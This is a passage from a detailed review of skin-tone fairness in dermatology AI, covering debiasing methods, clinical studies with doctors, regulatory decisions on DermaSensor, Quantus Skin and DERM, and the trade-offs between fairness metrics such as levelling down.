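Separate cut-offs for each skin type are harder to justify for diagnosis than for outlining a rash. For outlining, the best cut-off for each skin type is the one whose outline most closely matches the true area. In a cancer test, a lower cut-off finds more cancers but also sends more healthy people for biopsy, so someone has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each extra cancer found.

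### Removing the parts that respond to skin

Some of a network's filters respond to a mole and others to the skin around it. *Enhancing Fairness in Skin Lesion Classification for Medical Diagnosis Using Prune Learning* (Paxton, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2025) tests pruning, or deleting, the filters that respond to skin. A mole fills a small part of the picture, so a filter that responds to it gives a few high values and many low ones. A filter that responds to skin gives moderate values nearly everywhere, with a dip at the mole. The Hull team told the two apart by skewness, which measures whether a set of numbers has its longer tail on the high or low side. They deleted the filters with a long low tail and retrained the rest. The method needs skin tone labels only to check the result.

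Deleting 229 filters from VGG11, an older network design, reduced the average sensitivity gap between skin types I to III and types IV to VI from 6.7 percentage points to 5.1 on images from the 2019 ISIC contest. Accuracy rose from 78% to 79%, and the network had a sixth fewer weights. A rival method, which picks filters by comparing skin tone groups, left the gap at 6.9 points with its usual settings. When it also disabled 229 filters, the gap was 5.3 points, but accuracy fell to 76%.

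These differences are small, and the team doesn't report how much they vary between training runs. In a newer type of network, five versions of the pruning gave gaps between 6.2 and 10.0 points, compared with 7.4 for the original. Even if the improvement in VGG11 is real, about three quarters of the gap remains, so attention to the surrounding skin was probably not the main cause.

The approach also assumes that the disease covers only a small part of the photograph. Eczema can cover most of it, and a filter that had learned to recognise eczema would then produce the same pattern of values as a filter for healthy skin. Pruning by this rule could therefore delete filters the network needs to recognise the disease.

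### Synthetic training images

An image generator could supply training pictures that nobody has taken. *Improving dermatology classifiers across populations using images generated by large diffusion models* (2022) was an early proposal to do this. The most cited experiment is *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (2024), by Ktena, Wiles and colleagues at Google.

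Ktena and colleagues trained a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into a picture, on skin images with and without diagnoses, so that it could generate pictures of a given disease in a given kind of patient. They generated pictures of equal numbers of men and women, keeping each disease as common as in the real data, and trained a classifier on the real and generated pictures together. The labelled pictures came from 16,530 cases in Hawaii and California. To make the problem harder, they removed real pictures until the under-represented sex had at most 100.

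The generated pictures improved sensitivity for high-risk conditions by 27.3% on similar patients and by 63.5% on pictures from Australia, where the gap between the sexes also became 7.5 times smaller. This result is only indirect evidence about skin tone. A melanoma looks much the same on men and women, so a generator trained on pictures of it on one sex can plausibly produce pictures of it on the other. A rash changes colour with skin tone, so a generator trained on few pictures of it on dark skin has little basis for showing it accurately.

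In a 2023 preprint of the same work, Ktena and colleagues had three dermatologists examine 488 of the generated pictures. The dermatologists judged half of them good enough to diagnose, and their leading diagnosis matched the intended disease 56% of the time, compared with 54% for real pictures of the same diseases. Public image generators did far worse in Joerg's study. But even if the average picture is plausible, pictures of rare combinations could still be wrong. The generator learned from fewer than 50 real melanomas, and experts had been highly confident of the diagnosis in only five of them.

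Ktena's team warns that a generator may draw some combinations of disease and patient wrongly, and that the classifier would then make confident mistakes on them. They recommend using synthetic images only while continuing to collect real ones. In their chest X-ray experiments, a classifier trained only on synthetic images could outperform one trained on real images, but in dermatology the real images mattered more.

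Other researchers recolour real photographs instead. A method called CIRCLe redraws each training picture in other skin types and penalises the network if its internal description of the lesion changes. Another method shifts the lightness and yellowness of the pixels by the typical difference between two skin types, which takes far less computing. Recolouring seems reasonable for moles, but a recoloured picture of eczema would keep the redness and surface texture of a light-skinned case, and eczema often looks different on dark skin.

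### Whether a fix works in another hospital

A repair that closes a gap in one hospital can create one in another, because it adjusts the network to one set of pictures and the second hospital may have different cameras, patients and diseases. Suppose that in one hospital the software scores everyone with dark skin one standard deviation too low, as in the invented melanoma example earlier, and the developer lowers the cut-off for dark skin to match. Sensitivity and specificity are then 90% for both groups. If a second hospital has better lighting and its scores for dark skin are not too low, the lowered cut-off would make the software wrongly flag 39% of healthy people with dark skin, compared with 10% of healthy people with light skin.

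Ktena and colleagues cite Schrouff and colleagues (2022) for the point that a model that is fair where its developers trained it may not be fair elsewhere. The largest test of this is *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024). They trained 3,456 networks to find signs of disease in chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, using six training methods, some of them meant to remove bias by age, sex or race. The methods worked on the hospital's own patients. For example, networks trained the ordinary way missed an enlarged heart at rates that differed by 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults, and some of the other methods closed that gap with little loss of AUROC.

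Yang's team then tested the same networks on X-rays from other hospitals. Networks with a high AUROC in Boston tended to have one elsewhere too, but fairness was much less predictable. In five of the 16 combinations of disease and patient characteristic, the networks that were fairer in Boston were less fair elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was weak. For those eight combinations, a developer who picked the fairest network in Boston would have had little reason to expect it to remain the fairest elsewhere. Closing the gap in error rates could also make the predicted probabilities less reliable for some groups than for others.

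This is strong evidence about X-rays but only a reason for caution about skin. Yang's team included skin images from the ISIC archive, but they compared age and sex rather than skin tone, and they tested the repairs only on images from the same archive. The studies of skin tone repairs described above did not test on images from a new source either. Daneshjou's team tested on other pictures from the same clinics, Shah's team mixed both collections in training and testing, and the Hull and psoriasis experiments tested on data held back from the datasets they trained on. The evidence from moving a dermatology model to a new place mostly concerns differences in the mix of diseases. When Rikhye and colleagues took Google's model to Stanford, adjusting it to the local mix helped a great deal, but the adjustment used Stanford's own cases, and each new clinic would have to repeat it.

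Yang's team froze each trained network and tested how well its internal numbers could predict a patient's race, sex or age. The networks whose numbers predicted these least well were often the fairest in new hospitals, which supports repairs such as pruning that stop a network from using this information. Separate models for each skin tone rest on the opposite idea, that the network should use the patient's skin tone. Leaving out race does little harm when reading a chest X-ray, because fluid around the lungs looks the same in everyone. Leaving out skin tone may also be sensible for moles. But a network can't distinguish inflamed skin from a bruise in a purple patch without information about how dark the surrounding skin is, so the advice from X-rays could well be wrong for rashes.

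## Software in use: doctors, patients and regulators

Testing software on a set of photographs doesn't measure how people act on its answers. A doctor can accept or ignore the software's suggestion, so a model that is equally accurate for everyone can still help some patients less if doctors use its advice differently for them. Groh and colleagues built their nine-category classifier to find out whether this happens.

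### Doctors working with a classifier

The participants were 389 dermatologists, 459 primary care physicians and 270 trainees and other doctors, from 39 countries. The test set had 364 photographs of 46 skin diseases, and about a third of the photographs showed skin of types V and VI. Eight diseases made up most of the set, including atopic dermatitis, Lyme disease and cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a rare cancer that can look like eczema.

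Doctors saw one photograph at a time, with no information about the patient, and typed up to three diagnoses. A website then showed the classifier's suggestion, which the doctor could put first, add to the list or reject, before giving the correct answer. The accuracy figures come from the first ten photographs seen by each of the 296 dermatologists and 350 primary care physicians who passed a simple attention check and reached the tenth photograph.

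The task was hard, and without help dermatologists had the right disease among their three guesses 38% of the time, and primary care physicians 19%. Across all the doctors, accuracy was four percentage points lower on skin types V and VI than on types I to IV. The gap was much larger for some diseases. Dermatologists' leading diagnosis was right 20 points less often on dark skin for Lyme disease, 19 points less often for pityriasis rosea (a common rash that clears up by itself) and 18 points less often for atopic dermatitis. Experience with dark skin seemed to matter for the primary care physicians. Those who said most or all of their patients were white were seven points less accurate on dark skin than on light.

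The doctors also said whether they would order a biopsy. On dark skin, dermatologists chose a biopsy less often for the lymphoma and more often for atopic dermatitis and pityriasis rosea. In a real clinic, patients with dark skin would therefore have had more needless biopsies and fewer that find cancer.

The classifier was about equally accurate across skin types, correctly identifying the eight main diseases 58% of the time on dark skin and 56% on light skin. Its suggestions helped both groups of doctors considerably.

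| Accuracy on the eight main diseases | Dermatologists | Primary care physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Leading diagnosis, without help | 27% | 13% |
| Leading diagnosis, with the classifier | 36% | 22% |
| Any listed diagnosis, without help | 37% | 17% |
| Any listed diagnosis, with the classifier | 60% | 47% |

For primary care physicians, however, the classifier's help widened the accuracy gap between light and dark skin by five points. A third of the photographs showed dark skin, so an average gain of nine points implies that these doctors gained roughly 11 points on light skin and 6 on dark. Patients with dark skin would have been better off with the classifier, but further behind patients with light skin. Groh's team found no significant widening among dermatologists.

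The team suggests that the classifier prompts doctors to consider diseases they can't rule out, and that generalists know less about what they can rule out on dark skin. A generalist who has mostly seen pink rashes may reject a correct suggestion because the rash in the photograph is purple. This explanation is plausible, but the team did not test it. Alternatively, a larger share of the classifier's correct answers on dark skin may have been for photographs the doctors had already got right, so its suggestions helped less. Comparing how often doctors accepted correct suggestions on each skin tone would help distinguish the two explanations.

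The order of the buttons on the screen mattered more than skin tone. For half the doctors, the top button kept their own list, and for the other half it put the classifier's suggestion first. Aided accuracy was lower when the top button kept the doctor's own list, by 12 points for dermatologists and 7 points for primary care physicians. Tests of the classifier alone would not have shown this effect or the wider gap.

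Wrong suggestions did little harm. Doctors replaced a correct leading diagnosis with a wrong suggestion in fewer than 2% of cases. Groh's team also gave half the doctors a version of the classifier with 65% of its errors corrected, to simulate a better future model. Compared with dermatologists working alone, primary care physicians were four percentage points more accurate with that version and five points less accurate with the real classifier.

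The experiment has several limits. A doctor in a clinic can ask about tick bites, touch the rash and look at it in better light, and nobody knows whether this would narrow the gap or widen it. The team picked the eight main diseases partly because three dermatologists expected them to show gaps, so the average gap across all skin disease may be smaller. The doctors also learned the right answer after every photograph, which is faster feedback than they usually get in practice, so they could judge how far to trust the classifier.

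### An app in Uganda and a contract in the Basque Country

In one of the first tests of a commercial product on dark skin, researchers in 2019 tried Skin Image Search, an app from the Swedish company First Derm, on patients in Uganda. According to *Mole or cancer?* (2025), an investigation by the Spanish news organisation Civio, the app had been trained mainly on photographs of white skin, and its accuracy fell from 70% to 17%.

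Those two numbers come from different patients, who probably had different diseases and whose photographs came from different cameras, so the gap between them may not be due to skin tone, though people often cite it as a measure of skin tone bias. A network in Kunwor's study lost about two thirds of its score when it was tested on the public's phone pictures instead of cancer archives, and most of the phone pictures show light skin. A large fall can therefore happen without much change in skin tone. The test did show that the app was of little use to those patients, whatever the reason.

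Civio reported mainly on Quantus Skin, a program that estimates from a photograph how likely a spot is to be cancer. In 2022 Osakidetza, the Basque public health service, awarded the program's maker, Transmural Biotech, a 1.6 million euro contract for AI that reads medical images. General practitioners would send the photograph and the program's estimate to the hospital's dermatologists, who would use the estimate to decide whom to see first. The contract required sensitivity and specificity of at least 85%.

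A published study by dermatologists at the Ramón y Cajal hospital in Madrid and optics researchers, with funding and technical help from the company, found a sensitivity of 69.1% for melanoma and a specificity of 80.2%. The program missed nearly one melanoma in three and wrongly flagged about one harmless mole in five. The researchers defended this balance by arguing that the program only sorts referrals and that fewer false alarms would shorten waiting times. Josep Malvehy, who heads the skin cancer unit at the Hospital Clínic in Barcelona, disagreed and told Civio that he would want a sensitivity of at least 92%. Malvehy's standard seems better, because a melanoma patient sent to the back of the queue can die from the delay.

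The company's chief executive, David Fernández Rodríguez, blamed the photographs. He said users had not cropped them as instructed and that reliability improved once they did. That is possible, but the dermatologists in the study specialise in photographing suspicious spots. If they could not follow the instructions, general practitioners will probably do worse, and Fernández said that Basque primary care doctors were not well trained to take the pictures.

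He also pointed to a more flattering measure, the negative predictive value, which is the share of cleared patients who are healthy. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 spots are melanomas. At the published rates, the program would miss 6 melanomas and correctly clear 786 of the 980 harmless spots. Of the 792 spots it cleared, 99.2% would be harmless, but a program that cleared every spot would reach 98%. When a disease is rare, this measure is high for almost any program, so it would look reassuring even for a group of patients in whom the program missed most cancers.

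None of these figures covers dark skin. Quantus Skin was trained first on about 56,000 images from the ISIC archive, most of them of light skin, and then on images from 513 patients at the Madrid hospital, all of them white. The Madrid researchers did not study the effect of skin colour and named this as a main limitation. More than 60,000 people of North African and sub-Saharan origin live in the Basque Country, yet the government's register of algorithms lists the program as needing no measures to promote equality. Asked about this, Fernández said he did not "want to get into the issue of ethnic minorities" and that he was offering a tool "with its limitations".

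In February 2025 Osakidetza said that the program had passed validation and was being integrated. By the time Civio published its investigation in July, the health service said that it was still testing the program and would base its decision on the results. It did not explain why the published figures fell short of the contract.

### DermaSensor and the FDA

DermaSensor is a handheld device that examines a spot on the skin with light instead of photographing it. It touches the spot, pulses white light into it and measures how much comes back at 47 wavelengths, which depends partly on the size and density of the cells. A program turns the measurements into either "Monitor" or "Investigate Further", and gives "Investigate Further" results a score from 1 to 10. In January 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the device for doctors who are not dermatologists, to help them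 decide whether to refer a patient aged 40 or over with a spot that already looks suspicious.

Innolitics' *DEN230008* reproduces the FDA's decision summary, which describes the main trial. Thirty primary care physicians in the United States and Australia scanned 1,579 suspicious spots on 1,005 patients and had every spot biopsied. The device flagged 95.5% of the cancers and severely abnormal moles, compared with 83.0% for the physicians' judgement. But its specificity was only 20.7%, compared with 54.2% for the physicians. It flagged 82% of all the spots for investigation, so a program that picked the same number at random would have had a sensitivity of 82% on average.

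| Fitzpatrick type | Patients in the trial | Melanomas and severely abnormal moles | Flagged by the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 99 | 10 | 10 |
| II | 278 | 12 | 11 |
| III | 352 | 14 | 11 |
| IV | 148 | 5 | 4 |
| V | 110 | 6 | 5 |
| VI | 18 | 1 | 1 |

The trial had 128 patients with skin of types V and VI, 13% of the total. However, 976 of the 1,005 patients were White and seven were Black. Even if all 29 patients who were not White had type V or VI skin, at least 99 of the 128 were White. Some of them may have been Latino patients with brown skin, but many were probably people with fairly light skin who said they rarely burn. A trial can therefore meet a target for types V and VI without enrolling many people with dark skin.

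The FDA's main evidence of safety for melanoma on skin types IV to VI was 12 lesions. The device flagged ten and the physicians eight. The agency said this suggested a margin of safety, but the difference is only two lesions, and the 95% confidence interval for the device's sensitivity runs from about 55% to 95%. The FDA evidently had doubts too, because the labelling includes a warning that there is less data on melanoma in these patients. Doctors are to base referral of these patients for a suspicious pigmented spot mainly on their own concern. The device is therefore authorised for melanoma on darker skin, but its result should carry little weight.

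DermaSensor's *Clinical Compendium 2025* (2025) reports combined results for the three common skin cancers. Sensitivity was 96.5% for skin types I to III and 92.2% for types IV to VI, consistent with 6 of 173 cancers missed in the first group and 4 of 51 in the second. The company calls these figures similar and states that skin colour has not been found to affect the results, as it has for software that reads images. With so few misses, chance could easily explain the difference.

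Specificity also differed, at 18.7% for types I to III and 25.1% for types IV to VI, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. As with ModelDerm on DDI, the pattern suggests that something about darker skin, or about the kinds of harmless spots these patients had, lowers the scores slightly. This is consistent with *Impact of Skin Pigmentation On The Performance of Biomedical Optics Devices*, in which Pfefer, Lin and colleagues at the FDA describe melanin as a significant confounding factor for many optical technologies, whose effects can remain after manufacturers try to correct for them.

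The FDA also looked at a study in which 77 primary care physicians judged photographs of 136 spots, said whether they would refer the patient, then saw the device's result and could change their minds. Their sensitivity for melanoma rose from 68.8% to 75.4%. Averaging the published figures by skin type shows that sensitivity rose from 72% to 81% on the 20 lesions on types I to III, but fell from 56% to 52% on the five lesions on types IV and V. There were no lesions on type VI.

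The fall in sensitivity comes from two lesions on type IV skin, where it went from 72.7% to 57.8%. A "Monitor" result on one of them could have caused the fall by persuading enough doctors to drop a correct referral. Five lesions can't show that the device harms patients with darker skin, but they don't support the FDA's statement that it improved doctors' performance for types I to VI either. The fall is also in the same direction as the effect Groh's team found among primary care physicians.

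Very little of the data used to develop the algorithm before the trial came from dark skin. Of the 1,067 patients whose spots were used to train it, 11 had a recorded skin type of V or VI, and 367 had no recorded type. A second set of 438 patients, used for tuning, included 70 with type V or VI.

The FDA authorised the device on condition that the company test it further in groups with little representation in the earlier studies, The Hospitalist reported. BiotechHunter's *DermaSensor Postmarket Surveillance Study* lists a trial of 396 participants that began in October 2024 and should finish collecting its main data in April 2027, with sites in Morehead City, North Carolina, and New Smyrna Beach, Florida. The three entry criteria in Clinical Trials Finder's *DermaSensor Postmarket Surveillance Study* admit people of any ethnic group aged 40 or over with a spot that might be melanoma, but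 set no minimum number of participants with dark skin. If the new trial found melanomas on types IV to VI at the same rate as the first one, it would add about five. It may find more, because it recruits only people with possible melanomas, but its sites in two coastal towns in the American South-East would have to recruit a great many patients with dark skin to settle how well the device works for them.

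### The FDA's rules for later devices

The FDA's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (Federal Register, March 2026) made it easier to bring to market a related group of devices, those that help dermatologists decide whether to biopsy a suspicious spot. The group already had two products, MelaFind (approved in 2011) and Nevisense (approved in 2017). Makers of similar devices previously had to go through the FDA's full approval process. They can now instead show that a new device is as safe and effective as one already on sale, which usually takes less time.

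In exchange, companies must test each device on patients of the ages, body sites and skin types it is intended for, and analyse accuracy for each relevant subgroup. The labelling must describe the patients whose data trained the algorithm and name any group for which the company has not validated the device. Sensitivity for the cancers most likely to spread must be at least 90%, unless the company can justify a lower figure on clinical grounds. Companies must also collect data after launch unless the FDA decides the earlier evidence is enough.

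Several of these rules came out of a July 2022 meeting of the FDA's outside advisers. The advisers wanted every skin type studied, with some flexibility for groups in which skin cancer is rare. They also suggested that the agency list biased performance between populations as a separate risk. The FDA instead treated it as part of the risk of false results and added the subgroup and labelling rules to deal with it. Most of the advisers thought there was too little information to write adequate rules, and some opposed the easier route. The FDA answered that it had enough information, partly because a doctor makes the final decision.

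Under the labelling rule, a dermatologist can at least find out when nobody has validated a device on type VI skin. The subgroup rule offers weaker protection, because an analysis of one or two melanomas can't reliably show how many the device would miss. The order relies on data collected after launch to fill that gap. The plan for DermaSensor is the same, and it has not yet produced results.

### DERM and NICE

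The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service (NHS) in England on treatments and technology. It has assessed DERM, a program made by Skin Analytics. DERM matters more than most such programs because it can act without a doctor. A member of staff photographs the spot with a phone and a magnifying lens. If DERM labels the spot benign, the patient leaves the urgent cancer pathway with advice on what to watch for. If DERM labels it cancerous or pre-cancerous, a dermatologist reviews the case.

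Such a system is appealing because NHS dermatologists receive 1.2 million referrals a year, about 60% of them for suspected skin cancer, and only 6% of those urgent cases turn out to be cancer, according to NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025). Meanwhile, people with painful conditions such as psoriasis wait for appointments. In May 2025 NICE allowed NHS services to use DERM for three years while the company gathers more evidence.

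NICE made it a condition that a health professional review the cases of people with black or brown skin, because there was too little data on them. According to its draft guidance, *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2024), people with black or brown skin supplied around 3% of all the data on DERM and a second program. These limited data suggested that DERM was accurate for them, but NICE wanted more evidence to be certain. In March 2026 NICE updated its plan for collecting the missing evidence but did not change its recommendations.

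The condition is a sensible precaution, but it may protect patients less than it seems to. A reviewer who sees the same photograph faces the same difficulty as the software, and the dermatologists in the Stanford test also missed far more cancers on dark skin. The review can help only if the reviewer is free to call patients in and is not swayed by DERM's "benign" result. If DERM missed one cancer in ten and the reviewer caught half of those, the share missed would fall from 10% to 5%. The review adds a modest £8.20 if NHS staff do it, or £17 if the company's dermatologist does, to the £30 cost of the assessment.

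Neil Daly, the founder of Skin Analytics, reads the condition for black or brown skin as applying to Fitzpatrick types V and VI (Daly, in *NICE recommends DERM for early use within the NHS*). Many South Asian people have brown skin of type IV. Under Daly's reading the software could discharge them without a review, although NICE's wording seems to include them. Clinics that use DERM need to settle which patients the condition covers, and they need a way to decide a patient's skin type that does not depend on which member of staff does the assessment.

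In a consultation comment published by NICE, one respondent argued that NICE was overlooking the harm done by the present system. The respondent said that one in three melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas (another common skin cancer) are in patients referred as non-urgent, and that the resulting delays fall more heavily on older, Black and Asian patients. If that is right, caution about DERM harms the patients it is meant to protect. However, NICE assessed DERM for patients already on the urgent pathway. DERM would help non-urgent patients only by freeing appointments, and NICE considers it unclear whether that would happen.

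### What happens in clinics

The same device can perform very differently from one clinic to the next. In a study at one American primary care site, where patients chose which spots to scan, DermaSensor correctly cleared 60.7% of harmless spots (its specificity). In a study at three dermatology clinics in Pittsburgh, again with spots that patients were worried about, it cleared only 9.4%. Neither result is broken down by skin type, but if the false alarm rate can vary this much, a gap between skin tones measured in one place may not hold in another.

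Tests on existing photographs also leave out the decision about which spots to test. DermaSensor is for spots that a doctor already finds suspicious. If doctors overlook more cancers on dark skin, the device is never used on those cancers, and a trial does not count them as misses. The sensitivity figures for darker skin therefore cover only cancers that a primary care physician had noticed and chosen to biopsy. DermaSensor's maker acknowledges that its trial could not show how the device would affect decisions to biopsy skin of colour.

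The evidence from DERM's use will have a similar problem. Skin Analytics offers the NHS a discount for sharing the biopsy results of spots that DERM has assessed. Dermatologists rarely biopsy a spot that the software has called harmless, so a missed melanoma will appear in the data only if the patient comes back, possibly years later and at another hospital. The review that NICE requires should find some of these misses among patients with black or brown skin, so it will add to the evidence as well as protect patients.

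Few patients with dark skin enter such studies, mainly because few of them get the cancers that the devices look for. Trials also recruit where skin cancer is common, and DermaSensor's sites included Florida, Arizona and Australia. Entry rules then exclude some of the remaining patients. DermaSensor's trial excluded spots on the palms and soles and under the nails, the usual sites of acral lentiginous melanoma, which is the most common form of melanoma in Black people. Doctors can't use the device on a dark patch on the sole of a Black patient's foot.

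Developers leave out acral melanomas for practical reasons too. The Virgen del Rocío hospital in Seville diagnoses about 150 melanomas a year, only two or three of them acral. José Juan Pereyra Rodríguez, a dermatologist there, told Civio that his team had removed acral cases from the training data for its experimental program because the program did worse with them and there were too few to train on separately. He estimated that collecting enough would take about 50 years. His team tells people not to use the program on acral spots.

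A larger trial would help only if it were much larger. DermaSensor's trial found a total of 7 melanomas and severely abnormal moles on skin types V and VI among its 1,005 patients. Finding 50 at the same rate would take about 7,200 patients, and if the device then flagged 45 of the 50, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would still run from 79% to 96%. The number needed is probably higher, since most of the type V and VI patients in that trial were White.

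Software that reads photographs is easier to test on dark skin. Hospitals with many dark-skinned patients could search their pathology records for confirmed cancers and send the matching photographs, as Stanford did for DDI. A company could then test its program on them within weeks. DermaSensor has to touch the spot before a surgeon removes it, so testing it requires a new patient for each cancer on dark skin.

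## Choosing what a fair system must equalise

The FDA normally expects devices like Nevisense to catch at least 90% of the most dangerous skin cancers, and the Basque contract specified a sensitivity of 85%. Neither figure limits how much worse the software may do on dark skin than on light. To set a limit, a regulator or developer has to choose a fairness target, which specifies the people a system must treat alike, in which respect, by which measure and how closely. Reasonable targets can conflict, so the choice partly determines which patients bear the errors.

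### Six possible requirements

Most published targets require some statistic to match between groups. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, write several of these targets as probabilities, and the table extends their notation. D is 1 if the software flags a person, Y is 1 if the person has cancer, S is the risk score and A is the skin tone group.

| Requirement | What must hold in every group | In symbols |
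|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy | The same share of all answers are right | P(D = Y, given A) |
| Equal sensitivity | The software flags the same share of people with cancer | P(D = 1, given Y = 1 and A) |
| Equal predictive value | The same share of flagged people have cancer | P(Y = 1, given D = 1 and A) |
| Calibration | Of the people with score s, a share s have cancer | P(Y = 1, given S = s and A) = s |

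Sensitivity matters to people with an undetected melanoma, predictive value to people who have just had a positive result, and calibration to doctors who read a risk off the screen. If a calibrated program gives 200 people a risk of 5%, about ten of them have cancer, whatever their skin tone. Equal accuracy gives patients no protection when the disease is rare, because a program can score well by clearing everyone.

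A fairness target can allow differences between groups. It can set a minimum, such as a sensitivity of 85% in every group, and ignore differences above it. Or it can compare each model's lowest group score and favour the model where that score is highest. Philosophers call this second rule maximin, and Hertweck and colleagues trace it to John Rawls, who argued that inequalities should benefit the least advantaged.

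Worst-group performance depends on how many groups the tester makes. If a model is right 80% of the time for everyone and is tested on 300 cases in three equal groups, the lowest group will score about 77% on average by chance alone. With six groups, it will score about 73%. Shen and colleagues reported SkinGPT-R1's worst-group performance across six skin types in Fitzpatrick17k but three in DDI, so the two results are not directly comparable.

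### Why the requirements conflict

Suppose software has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 in each of two groups of 1,000 patients. In one group 5% have cancer, and in the other 1%.

| | 5% have cancer | 1% have cancer |
|---|---|---|
| People with cancer | 50 | 10 |
| Correctly flagged | 45 | 9 |
| People without cancer | 950 | 990 |
| Wrongly flagged | 190 | 198 |
| Accuracy | 80.5% | 80.1% |
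| Chance that a positive result is right | 45/235 = 19% | 9/207 = 4% |

The software makes errors at the same rates in both groups. But for each cancer it finds, it sends about five people for further tests in the first group and 23 in the second, because cancer is less common in the second group.

The developer could raise the cut-off for the second group until 19% of its positive results were correct, as in the first group. If the scores of ill and healthy people follow bell curves of equal width, sensitivity in the second group would fall from 90% to about 56%, so the software would miss more than four cancers in ten instead of one in ten. To raise the predictive value without missing more cancers, the developer would need software that ranks patients by risk more accurately.

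Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a general version of this conflict in 2017. They considered three properties of a risk score: it is calibrated in each group, its average for people with the disease is the same in every group, and so is its average for people without the disease. No score can have all three unless the disease is equally common in the groups or the score predicts perfectly.

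The proof takes a few lines. If the scores are calibrated, the average score of everyone in a group equals the share with the disease, p. Let y be the average score of ill people and x the average score of healthy people. Then:

p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, so x = p × (1 − y) / (1 − p)

If a calibrated system gives people with cancer an average score of 0.30 in both groups, healthy people must average 0.037 in a group where 5% have cancer and 0.007 in one where 1% do. When people with cancer average the same score in both groups, the averages for healthy people can match only if the disease rates match or if the software never errs, scoring everyone with cancer 1 and everyone else 0.

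A second theorem, by Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, shows that calibration is compatible with equalising one error rate across groups, such as the share of cancers missed, but in general not two. Even a method that equalises only one is no better than randomising some patients' predictions. *Fitzpatrick Thresholding for Skin Image Segmentation* cites both theorems as an obstacle to using separate cut-offs in diagnosis.

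The condition about disease rates matters a lot for melanoma, which is much rarer on dark skin. The conflict is milder for diseases that are about equally common in every group, and it doesn't arise in this form for shade matching, because everyone has a skin colour to match.

It also makes separate cut-offs controversial. In the worked example, under the same bell curves, equal sensitivity means flagging people in the first group once their risk reaches about 3.2%, and people in the second once it reaches 0.6%. A patient in the first group with a 2% risk therefore goes home, while a patient in the second with a 1% risk has a biopsy. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* defines discrimination as treating like cases differently without a significant enough moral difference, and two patients with the same risk seem to be like cases.

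That argument doesn't apply if the software scores dark skin too low, as ModelDerm seemed to on DDI. A patient with dark skin then has a higher risk than a patient with light skin who gets the same score, so a lower cut-off for dark skin treats patients with the same risk alike. Before setting a separate cut-off, a developer should therefore check whether the scores are calibrated on dark skin. This is hard with few cancers to check against, and an error in either direction would send the wrong people for biopsy.

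### Levelling down

A rule based only on the performance gap between skin tones can favour software that helps nobody. Suppose a hospital can replace its current melanoma software with one of three models. The current software and the three models all have the same specificity, and of every 1,000 melanomas, 900 are on lighter skin and 100 on darker skin.

| | Sensitivity, lighter skin | Sensitivity, darker skin | Gap in points | Melanomas found |
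|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 90% | 70% | 20 | 880 |
| Model A | 70% | 70% | 0 | 700 |
| Model B | 92% | 80% | 12 | 908 |
| Model C | 82% | 81% | 1 | 819 |

Model A closes the gap by levelling down. It misses 180 more melanomas than the current model and detects no more of them on dark skin. A common definition of fairness would still rank it first. *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence*, a study of missing medical data, defines one model as fairer than another if its performance gap is smaller. By the same rule, the HAM10000 model would rank first on DDI, although it missed nearly every cancer there.

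The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed the objection in the 1990s as a problem for anyone who values equality for its own sake. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell applied it to machine learning in 2023, and *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) cites their observation that methods for enforcing fairness often work partly by increasing harm to some groups. There is also evidence of this outside medicine. Meta changed how it delivers advertisements after a legal settlement over discrimination. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) reports that the change improved results on the settlement's measures but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities.

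Using maximin would rule out Model A but lead to Model C, whose lowest group score is 81%. Compared with Model B, Model C finds one more melanoma on dark skin and 90 fewer on light skin. Few patients of any skin tone would want a hospital to make that trade. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) proposes combining equality with a baseline for each group, which rules out levelling down. If each group's baseline is its current result, only Model B qualifies as a replacement, and it also narrows the gap by 8 points.

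The objection doesn't rule out that gaps matter in themselves, though some people think it does. Hertweck and colleagues explain that some egalitarians, such as G. A. Cohen and Larry Temkin, defend equality as an account of justice while accepting that people must weigh justice against other values. These egalitarians can say that Model A is better in one respect and still reject it. *Total lockdown and fairness towards the sufferer* (2024), part of a dispute about confining only the elderly during the COVID-19 pandemic, also argues that egalitarians can answer the objection.

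A gap between groups can also be evidence that someone has done wrong, whatever one thinks of equality. Hertweck and colleagues point out that a perfect classifier would give every patient the right answer, leaving no gap to compare. Real classifiers make mistakes, and comparing groups can show whether those mistakes mostly affect one group. Kong (2025), in *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?*, observes that most research on fair machine learning tacitly assumes that justice is about distributing goods equally. The levelling-down objection is strongest against that assumption.

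Seth Lazar and Jake Stone offer a principle that does not depend on it. In *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023), they argue that a model is just only if nobody could improve its results for disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate loss for advantaged ones. By this test, the current model is unjust because Model B exists. If Model A were the only alternative, the hospital would do nothing wrong by keeping the current model. Model B passes unless finding one more melanoma on dark skin justifies missing 90 on light skin. The principle leaves "disproportionate" undefined, so it settles extreme cases more easily than close ones.

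Lazar and Stone add that the cause of a gap affects how bad it is. They consider a gap less serious when it comes from an innocent statistical effect than when it comes from a camera designed around light skin. Their example is exam-monitoring software, which works worse on darker skin partly because of such cameras. Skin software involves both kinds of cause. Nobody is to blame for the fact that melanin absorbs light, but people chose the exposure settings, the training pictures and where to collect them.

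The cause of a performance gap also determines which fix would help the worse-served group. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* rejects levelling down as particularly questionable in medicine and matches remedies to causes. Developers need better labels if the existing ones are wrong, but they may need separate models or extra information about the patient if the same disease looks different in two groups, as eczema does on light and dark skin.

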